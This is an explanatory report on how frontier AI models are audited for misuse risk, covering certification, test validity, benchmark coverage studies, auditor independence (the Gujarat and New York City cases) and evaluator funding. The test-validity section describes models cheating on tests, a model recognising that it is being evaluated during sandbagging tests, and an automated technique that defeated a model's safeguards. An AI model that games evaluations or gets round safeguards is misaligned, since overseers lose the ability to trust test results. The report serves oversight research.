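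The certificate's scope also varies between products. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, an internal agent with limited access to data needs fewer controls than one that serves customers, and the company's "organizational ambition" is also a factor. The certificate lasts 12 months if the product is tested at least every three months. Schellman, where Sigman works, and the consultancy CompliancePoint both sell compliance services. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance but warns that a certificate does not guarantee safety.

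### Where commercial robustness helps against misuse

Some controls protect users from outsiders and also limit misuse by users themselves. A filter that catches disguised instructions from a stranger may also catch a disguised request from the user. Strong account security also protects the extra hacking access that approved security workers have. AIUC-1 also calls for an acceptable use policy, tools to detect breaches of it, and voice agents that disclose that they are AI. This disclosure would make the agents nearly useless for scams that impersonate pensioners' grandchildren.

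The tests protect different people. The victim of a prompt injection attack is often the paying customer, who therefore has a good reason to pay for the test. The man with the virus is himself a user, and his victims would be strangers who have no contract with anyone involved. Commercial demand will therefore tend to produce more testing for prompt injection than for misuse by users.

Greater reliability can even make misuse easier. A model that seldom invents facts is more useful to the airline's passengers, but also to a novice who can't tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one.

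### What makes a test valid

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to specify which claim a test supports, because different claims need different set-ups. The harness is an important part of the set-up. This software gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake.

To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness and largest budget that a capable user could reasonably have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget constant and use the same harness, or a fixed set of harnesses, for both. A plain harness can allow a fair comparison and still understate what each model could do. To test safeguards, evaluators should use the strongest attack that the kind of adversary they are testing against could credibly mount.

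When AISI raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. OpenAI advises evaluators to present a score that is still rising with the budget as a lower bound, and to report the expected cost of each success. If an attack works one time in twenty and each attempt costs $20, the expected cost is $400 per success, which would be cheap for a ransomware gang.

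Even with a suitable set-up, a score can mislead for several reasons:

- The model refuses. If evaluators forget to remove the refusals, they may count "I can't help with that" as a wrong answer and conclude that the model knows no virology.
- The model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6.
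- The model has seen the answers, either in its training data or online during the test.
- The test is broken, for instance because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong.
- The model underperforms deliberately. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that a high score might block its release, and it still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test, so the result is less reassuring than it looks.

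Even a test that avoids these problems can measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pathogen questions that test knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Reviewers should also check whether the test covers users with different levels of skill.

Safeguard tests are also difficult because attackers can write software. AISI's experts found a single technique that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests they tried, and they automated it with OpenAI's coding tool. A tester who only typed prompts by hand could have missed how serious the weakness was. However, OpenAI supplied the requests, so the test covered the forms of misuse that the company had thought to include.

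OpenAI has an interest in this advice because outsiders use such methods to judge its models. Some of the advice works against that interest, since stronger capability tests tend to make its models look more dangerous. Other parts suit OpenAI better. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models with Codex, its own product, and warns that an attacker with too large a budget could make a safeguard look worse than it is, without saying how large is too large. The technical advice on how to test a risk well is sound, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether to cover fraud or manipulation.

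### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

Even an accurate score measures only one of the factors that determine how much harm people do with a model. According to a 2024 draft guideline from NIST, misuse risk also depends on the motives, resources and constraints of malicious actors, and on society's defences.

Suppose 100 people a year try to make a weapon and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, so one succeeds in an average year. A model that makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed raises the average to 1.4. If the model also leads twice as many people to try, the average becomes 2.8. A capability test might help to estimate the increase in each person's chance of success, but not the increase in the number of people who try.

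Even the first change is hard to estimate without a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

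The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructors or written protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial is evidence of what the models could add, not of how well the safeguards worked.

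The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) achieved. With only nine successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large handicap from AI.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per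 cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Together, these results suggest that the AI models probably helped a little and very probably did not triple a novice's chances.

The participants' experience helps explain why models that outscore experts on written tests helped so little. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful.

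The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much a model released in late 2026 would help. More accurate models might not make the errors that held these participants back. The trial also included only novices, so it doesn't show how much the models could help an expert. And the participants had a well-stocked laboratory, which the man with the virus would have to find or build.

An auditor could therefore cite the trial as a reason not to treat a high biology score as proof of danger, but not as proof that a current model is safe. An auditor would also struggle to commission a new trial before a release, because this one took eight weeks and SecureBio had four days with Astra.

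### Four errors of scope

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a valid test of one part of a company can mislead people about the whole.

An auditor may test only the company's most tightly safeguarded product. Suppose the company's main chatbot reliably refuses to write fraudulent emails, but the company also sells marketing firms a version with looser filters that it has trained to be persuasive. A fraud gang registers as an advertising agency and uses that version to write to thousands of bank customers. The auditor's finding about the main chatbot is correct, but it doesn't apply to the version the gang used.

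The product may also change after the test. For example, an auditor might find in March that a model gives a stalker no useful help in tracing a woman who has moved to get away from him. In June, the company might let the same model, under the same name, search the web and remember earlier conversations. The stalker could then use it to piece together her new address from photographs, club newsletters and her friends' posts.

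In commercial assurance, AIUC proposes that any change to a product's model, instructions, tools, memory or permissions should trigger a review of the parts it affects. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Either rule would have required someone to reconsider the March result in June.

Harmless requests can also be combined into an attack. In separate conversations, a criminal could ask a model to list the software that a hospital uses, write a program that encrypts files, and draft a firm letter about an unpaid bill. Each request has an innocent purpose, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time would allow all of them. The criminal could then have an agent combine the results into an extortion attack. An auditor who tested the filter on single requests would find that it worked as designed, and would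 have to test the whole sequence to find the weakness.

Finally, an auditor may check the security of the product but not of other places where the model's weights are stored. For example, a company's public service might have strong passwords, usage limits and staff who watch for abuse, while the weights sit on a poorly protected research server. A foreign intelligence service could copy them, remove the model's refusals and use it to run thousands of false personas before an election. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

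A SOC 2 report might not reveal that someone could steal a model's weights from a research server, because it covers only the systems within its stated boundary, which could include the public service and leave out that server. A safeguard test would not reveal this either. If someone does steal the weights, the capability test is a better guide than the safeguard test to what the thief can do, because the evaluators ran the capability test with the model's refusals removed.

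## Studies that count which risks are covered

Whether misuse looks neglected depends largely on what researchers count. In four studies published between August 2025 and July 2026, they rated laws and company policies, sorted benchmark questions, scored published reports and graded companies. Almost none of the benchmark questions are about misuse, but it is prominent in the evidence used to grade the companies.

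### What laws and company policies include

Brundage and colleagues rated three kinds of text on the four groups of risk that they want audits to cover. One kind is company policies, which they rated together, giving a single rating for each group. These include the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

| Risk | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
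|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Partially included | Partially included | Fully included |
| Unintended behaviour | Partially included | Partially included | Fully included |
| Information security | Fully included | Fully included | Fully included |
| Harm from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence | Partially included | Not included | Partially included |

The table does not define "partially included". For misuse, it most likely means that a text covers some of the activities in the study's broad definition. The two state laws fit that reading, because they cover help with weapons but not most fraud. Illinois enacted its law after the study came out, and that law would presumably get the same rating.

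The "partially" rating would apply both to a law covering five kinds of misuse and to a law covering one. The shared rating for companies also hides their disagreements, such as whether to track manipulation, on which Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ. An auditor planning a year's work would need a separate rating for each company and each kind of misuse.

The "fully included" rating is generous to the EU Code. It describes the risks the Code can cover, but not every signatory has to test for all of them, because each one makes the first decision on whether risks such as fraud need testing.

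Brundage and colleagues also compared their four groups with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found two kinds that did not fit. Some incidents involved systems that are not general-purpose, such as Waymo's self-driving cars. Others did little harm, such as a machine learning book with citations that a model had made up. This is fair evidence that the four groups have no large gap for harms that have already happened and been reported. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, or about slow changes such as people losing skills they no longer practise, which Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out.

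It also cannot show how well audits cover misuse. Ransomware attacks and fake nude pictures of schoolgirls both count as "misuse", so the result would be the same whether auditors examined both or only one.

### What benchmark questions test

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how well public benchmarks cover the risks in the EU Code. They searched documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for benchmarks the companies use, picked five, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 come from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and 58,492 from BBQ, a test of social bias.

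The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests, from a list of 22 based on the Code. To check the model, experts labelled 597 questions themselves. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

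It found 31 questions on offensive hacking (about one in 6,300) and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (about one in 11,500). It labelled 104,640 questions as tests of whether a model invents facts and 56,249 as tests of bias.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the Code's four risks:

| Risk | Share of questions, as calculated in the study | Questions on the most directly relevant capability |
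|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

The 642 questions that directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception are 0.3 per cent of the total. Manipulation appears to be by far the best-tested risk only because the researchers counted invented facts and bias as parts of it. A model's wrong answer to a history question is little evidence of whether a propagandist could use the model to swing an election. The researchers also calculated the percentages by adding up labels, so questions with several labels may be counted twice.

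The CBRN figure is probably too high as well. More than half of it comes from a label for the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which the model gave to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The model also labelled 1,852 of the exam's questions as tests of invented facts and 1,855 as tests of reliability. These similar counts suggest that it often applied the three labels as a set rather than independently.

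The model may also have missed some questions on hacking and weapons. Such questions are so rare that the 597 questions that experts labelled probably included none, so the agreement scores are almost no evidence of whether the model can detect them. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for such errors to matter. They are probably right, because even if the model missed nine out of ten hacking questions, their true share would still be under 0.2 per cent.

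The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio's tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but do not include them in the six benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, records that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 of SecureBio's virology questions. Adding those would raise the number of questions about weapons from 17 to 367, still less than 0.2 per cent of the total. But an auditor would learn more about biological misuse from these 350 questions than from another 100,000 like those in MMLU.

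The share of questions about a risk is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone has tested it. AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network would count as one question, the same as a multiple-choice item about passwords.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also use confidential outside tests, but argue that tests outside the system of public accountability only confirm the gap. That is reasonable from the standpoint of the public, who can't see the results, but an auditor with access to a company's records could read them. The study supports the conclusion that a developer can't show that it follows the EU Code by citing these six benchmarks alone. It does not support the paper's stronger suggestion that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, because the sample left out the tests that developers use to look for them.

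### What developers and outsiders report

Counting reports avoids giving a long test more weight than a short one. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored these on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

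For most topics, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, with third parties scoring higher on all seven topics.

Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers built the sample. They kept developers' reports that ignored a topic and scored them 0, but they found outside studies largely by searching for the topic, so those studies were bound to say something about it. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a badly designed test can score 3 if the report describes it fully.

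The seven topics do not include misuse. The closest are sensitive content, which includes hate speech and targeted violence, and privacy, which includes attempts to extract personal data from a model. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because these cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study therefore does not show that outsiders examine weapons or hacking better than developers do.

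The study is more useful for explaining why companies cover some risks and not others. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it could damage their reputation. The sample is small, but these answers are consistent with the incentives in commercial assurance, where businesses have most reason to pay for tests that protect them.

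Coverage can also shrink. Meta reported detailed bias evaluations for its early models but only vague ones for the most recent release in the sample, and developers in general have reported much less about environmental impact since late 2023. One interviewee said their company plays down bias because of the political climate. Developers could likewise stop reporting on a risk they test for this year, especially if no law requires them to keep testing for it.

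### Which companies bring in outside testers

The Future of Life Institute's index has the most direct evidence on which companies test for misuse. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded the companies. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed.

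The table shows the outside organisations that appear in the index's summaries of each company's tests for biological and chemical risks and for hacking.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Dyno Therapeutics, as a partner | AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, CAISI | Irregular, CAISI, AISI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Panoplia Laboratories; unnamed testers | Unnamed testers |
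| Meta, Muse Spark | None named | None named |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | None named |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | No risk tests described | No risk tests described |

"None named" does not mean that no outsider tested the model, and the institute credits Meta with more external evaluation than before. Still, the index's findings clearly differ from the benchmark count. The three leading developers all had outsiders test for hacking and worked with outside organisations on biology. The index describes no tests of either risk at four of the nine companies.

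A company can hire an outsider to run a new hacking test without letting anyone check the tests it ran itself. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company has a genuinely independent review of its own safety evaluations. It also found that no company had run a trial with people to measure uplift from its flagship model in the index. The institute did not count Panoplia's laboratory trial, possibly because the trial comes from Google DeepMind's report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro.

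For dangerous capabilities, the index gives priority to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself, and deception or misaligned goals, but not to fraud or sexual images. Meta's own hacking assessment considered large-scale fraud and scams, and concluded that Muse Spark does not materially change the threat. Sexual images appear in a separate part of the index, on current harms, where reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children on a large scale. The index does not record whether anyone had tested for this harm before release.

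One reviewer objected to the companies' "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and to their failure to discuss how they choose risks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also has its own priorities. One of the index's six areas is existential safety, meaning plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban could therefore get a lower grade, even if it tests thoroughly for misuse.

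These priorities affect the grades more than they affect the names of the testers, which come mostly from the companies' own reports. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies say.

### Why the counts disagree

The choice of risks can reverse a ranking. Reuel and colleagues scored developers' own reports on social impacts, and DeepSeek averaged 0.77 to Anthropic's 0.51. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic has the highest overall grade and DeepSeek fails. Both results can be right, because DeepSeek reported more about costs and privacy, while Anthropic did far more to test its models for weapons and hacking risks. The studies also cover different periods, and Reuel and colleagues finished collecting reports in October 2025.

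For misuse, too, public benchmarks hardly touch hacking and weapons, but the leading developers' reports cover both in some depth. The benchmark count is more useful for judging whether an ordinary reader can check a developer's claims, and the index for judging whether any outsider has looked.

None of the four studies measures how often outsiders test for fraud or sexual images. Brundage and colleagues put both under misuse in general. Neither harm is among the four EU risks that Prandi and colleagues used, so questions about them could appear only under broader labels such as "lawlessness", which was applied to 1,353 questions. The studies are therefore consistent with the view that testers neglect these harms, but can't show whether they do.

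A better count would list each outside test of one model for one kind of misuse separately. For each test, it would record whether the test covered capabilities or safeguards, what access the testers had and how many days they worked. Developers would have to disclose that confidential tests took place, even if they withheld the results. Otherwise, a company that published one weak fraud test would appear to cover fraud better than one that had privately commissioned three good ones.

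## Evidence on auditor independence and payment

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor might soften its findings, or the two might agree on a scope that leaves out the most awkward risks. A field experiment on pollution auditors in India provides strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid can soften findings. The evidence about scope is weaker, and the most useful evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software.

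### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, in western India, factories that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor. The written rules were already strict before the experiment. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

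Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system was largely corrupt anyway. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

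The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
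- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were over it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low that they would look suspicious.

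The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the plants with the highest readings. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

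Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the new system is unlikely to have worked simply by attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks alone would be a weak remedy if plants could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Higher fees alone would not stop a plant from secretly paying the auditor extra.

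### What carries over to AI

AI auditors also have a reason to avoid upsetting a developer they want to work for again, and it may be stronger than it was for auditors in Gujarat. An audit team there could take on 15 plants a year, so a team with a full list would lose about 7 per cent of its work if one plant dropped it. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and an AI auditor with four clients would lose a quarter of its work if one left.

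The back-checks are much harder to copy because misuse risk has no agreed unit or limit. Gujarat's limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and anyone with the right equipment could test whether a chimney exceeded it. A second team can rerun a test of a model and catch an invented score, and OpenAI and SecureBio got similar results when each gave Astra the same virology questions. But if an auditor concludes that a model gives a novice "no meaningful help" with a pathogen, another expert might honestly disagree, so a back-check couldn't easily distinguish a lenient judgement from a reasonable one.

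Payment could therefore bias AI audits more than pollution audits, because AI auditors have more room for judgement, and the Gujarat reforms might do less to correct the bias. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

Evaluators chosen by developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings, as Irregular did about Astra. But that is one case, and nobody knows what an evaluator with no connection to OpenAI would have written. No comparable experiment has assigned AI auditors at random.

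AI developers can often negotiate what an audit covers, whereas in Gujarat the regulations fixed the report format and the pollutants that auditors had to measure. A plant could not legitimately ask its auditor to ignore sulphur dioxide, so the experiment is evidence about dishonest reporting of required measurements, not about how audit scope is negotiated.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

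City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion to have those tools audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit under the law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group selected and divides it by the highest share for any group. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent), so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.979. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor must do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but may leave out a group that makes up less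 than 2 per cent of the data.

The city's law sets no minimum ratio. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but an employer whose tool scored 0.5 could publish the figure and still comply. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, so an auditor could complete them without learning whether the tool rejects everyone over 55.

New York City's final rule requires an employer to have a hiring tool audited only if the tool is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways. If two companies buy the same software, and one gives its score the most weight while the other counts it equally with an interview, only the first needs an audit. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote a study of the law, said it gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it applies to them,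 according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

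The other employers may not have broken the law. A company without a report might have had no such tool, decided that the law did not cover its tool, or ignored its duty. Outsiders could not tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Readers face a similar problem when an AI developer's safety report does not mention fraud.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later searched more thoroughly for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) but did not find many more employers. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

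The published results were mostly favourable. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise against publishing, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

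Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If they were all women, the women's selection rate would be 33 per cent and the ratio 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratio could fall below 0.8 for many tools when the researchers accounted for such applicants.

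The city did not catch many problems either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misrouted 75 per cent of them.

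Reviewers need to know what to look for, as well as being independent. Employers do not pay the department, so fees can't explain why it missed so much. The comptroller blamed the department's procedures, since staff had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

### Softer findings or a convenient scope

Strong evidence shows that payment leads to more lenient findings. In Gujarat, the same audit firms answered the same questions more accurately when they worked under different terms. Researchers haven't shown how large this effect is in AI audits, but it would be surprising if there were none.

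New York's experience suggests that few audits appear when organizations can decide for themselves that they don't need one. It doesn't show that payment made auditors avoid awkward subjects, because the city's rules set the audit calculations and employers mostly used their discretion before any auditor arrived. There was also no comparison group of employers under a stricter law, so nobody knows how many audits a clearer definition would have produced.

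The city's auditors had some influence over what the law meant in practice. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that the law did not clearly define the tools it covered or what counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers had to settle the meaning themselves, and all three had a commercial interest in the result. They were therefore likely to settle on a scope that suited them, but the interviews are weaker evidence of this than an experiment would be.

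Independent payment and back-checks are sensible remedies when a misuse auditor tests whether a model helps with weapons but plays down what it finds. They don't widen the audit's scope, so if the contract leaves out fraud, even an auditor with complete financial independence can still produce a report that omits it.

### The rules on independence for AI developers

Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, restricts some financial ties between developers and auditors but leaves the developer in charge of hiring. According to Latham & Watkins, a developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and its payments to the auditor cannot depend on the results. McDermott, in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, interprets this as allowing no financial interest except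 payment for the service itself.

On that reading, the law would probably stop a developer in Illinois from also giving its safety auditor a lucrative consulting contract. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had both roles at the energy company Enron in the early 2000s. It earned millions in consulting fees while auditing Enron's accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud.

Even when an auditor's pay doesn't depend on the result, the developer can still choose a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer skipped half of its planned biology tests, and the developer pays the full fee but hires another firm for the following year. Other auditors learn that an unfavorable report can lose them a client. New York City's rule has the same weakness. It bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, or who work for either during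 the audit, but the employer still chooses the auditor.

SB 315 also requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects this to narrow the field of eligible auditors considerably. Accountants may lack the technical knowledge, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Many people with the right skills have worked for a developer, and some may still own its shares. The audit report must disclose such conflicts.

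Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protections. People who move between developers and auditors would face cooling-off periods, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A body modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of American public companies would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, this oversight could give auditors something to lose if their work was poor.

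AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a voluntary standard for evaluators. A shared standard can make it harder for developers to shop for an evaluator with easier terms if most qualified evaluators insist on it. But evaluators can still stay outside the standard and offer easier terms, and the standard can't require developers to hire an evaluator.

### Who pays the evaluators

Many of the best-known evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small organisations, and CNBC (2026) reports that most evaluators are non-profits. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

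METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the break-in at Hugging Face. Only some of OpenAI's assessors decline its money, so readers can't tell from an assessment alone, such as Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, whether OpenAI paid for it. A sentence in each published assessment stating whether OpenAI paid would remove this uncertainty.

Commercial evaluators have other sources of money. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors will presumably want a return, so it will probably favour the tests that business customers pay for.

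Anthropic pays for some outside evaluation directly. It has hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to place staff inside Anthropic who will test its safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to fund a trial of similar work themselves.

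An evaluator that refuses developers' money can publish a harsh finding without losing a fee, but it may still hesitate to do so because it needs the developer's permission to see confidential material. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need to be independent "financially and otherwise".

Donations also influence scope. The $71 million will allow METR to do much more of its existing work, but will not add fraud investigation to it. A donor who worries mainly about AI escaping human control has no particular reason to pay for tests of romance scams. Donor funding removes the developer's influence over the choice of risks but may replace it with the donor's.

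### Pooled funds, assigned auditors and government testing

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution of $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period.

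The contributions look adequate. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level of confidence might cost $1 million or more, so one company's smallest contribution could pay for up to ten. Qualified people would be harder to find than money. The fund would also need protection from its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial money, which is practical but would give the industry early influence over the rules. Rotating auditors would not be much protection on its own, because Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant when the false reports were common.

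Assigning auditors to developers would be the most direct way to prevent developers from shopping for a favorable one. A lottery worked in Gujarat because dozens of certified firms could all take the same measurements, and more firms wanted to join than the researchers needed. AI evaluators are less interchangeable, so a single lottery might assign virologists to test a model's hacking skills. Each kind of risk would need its own lottery, and some lotteries might have only one or two qualified entrants.

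Having an agency assign evaluators could also delay testing. SecureBio had four days to test Astra, and a developer would not want to lose two of them while the agency chose an evaluator. The agency could avoid the delay by assigning evaluators a year in advance, so that they had signed the confidentiality agreements and passed the security checks before the model was ready.

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, and they have access to classified knowledge. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and agility. Evidence from Gujarat and New York supports these doubts. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing, and New York's city department missed most of the problems that the comptroller later found. Government testers can also lack independence in other ways.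 The UK and US institutes test models by agreement with the developers, and their ministers decide what they study.

A mixed arrangement would probably work best. Private specialists, assigned by an outside body and paid from a common fund, could do most of the testing, and a government institute could rerun a random sample of their tests. This is close to the Gujarat package, and it would be most useful for risks that evaluators already know how to score, such as hacking and some biological risks.

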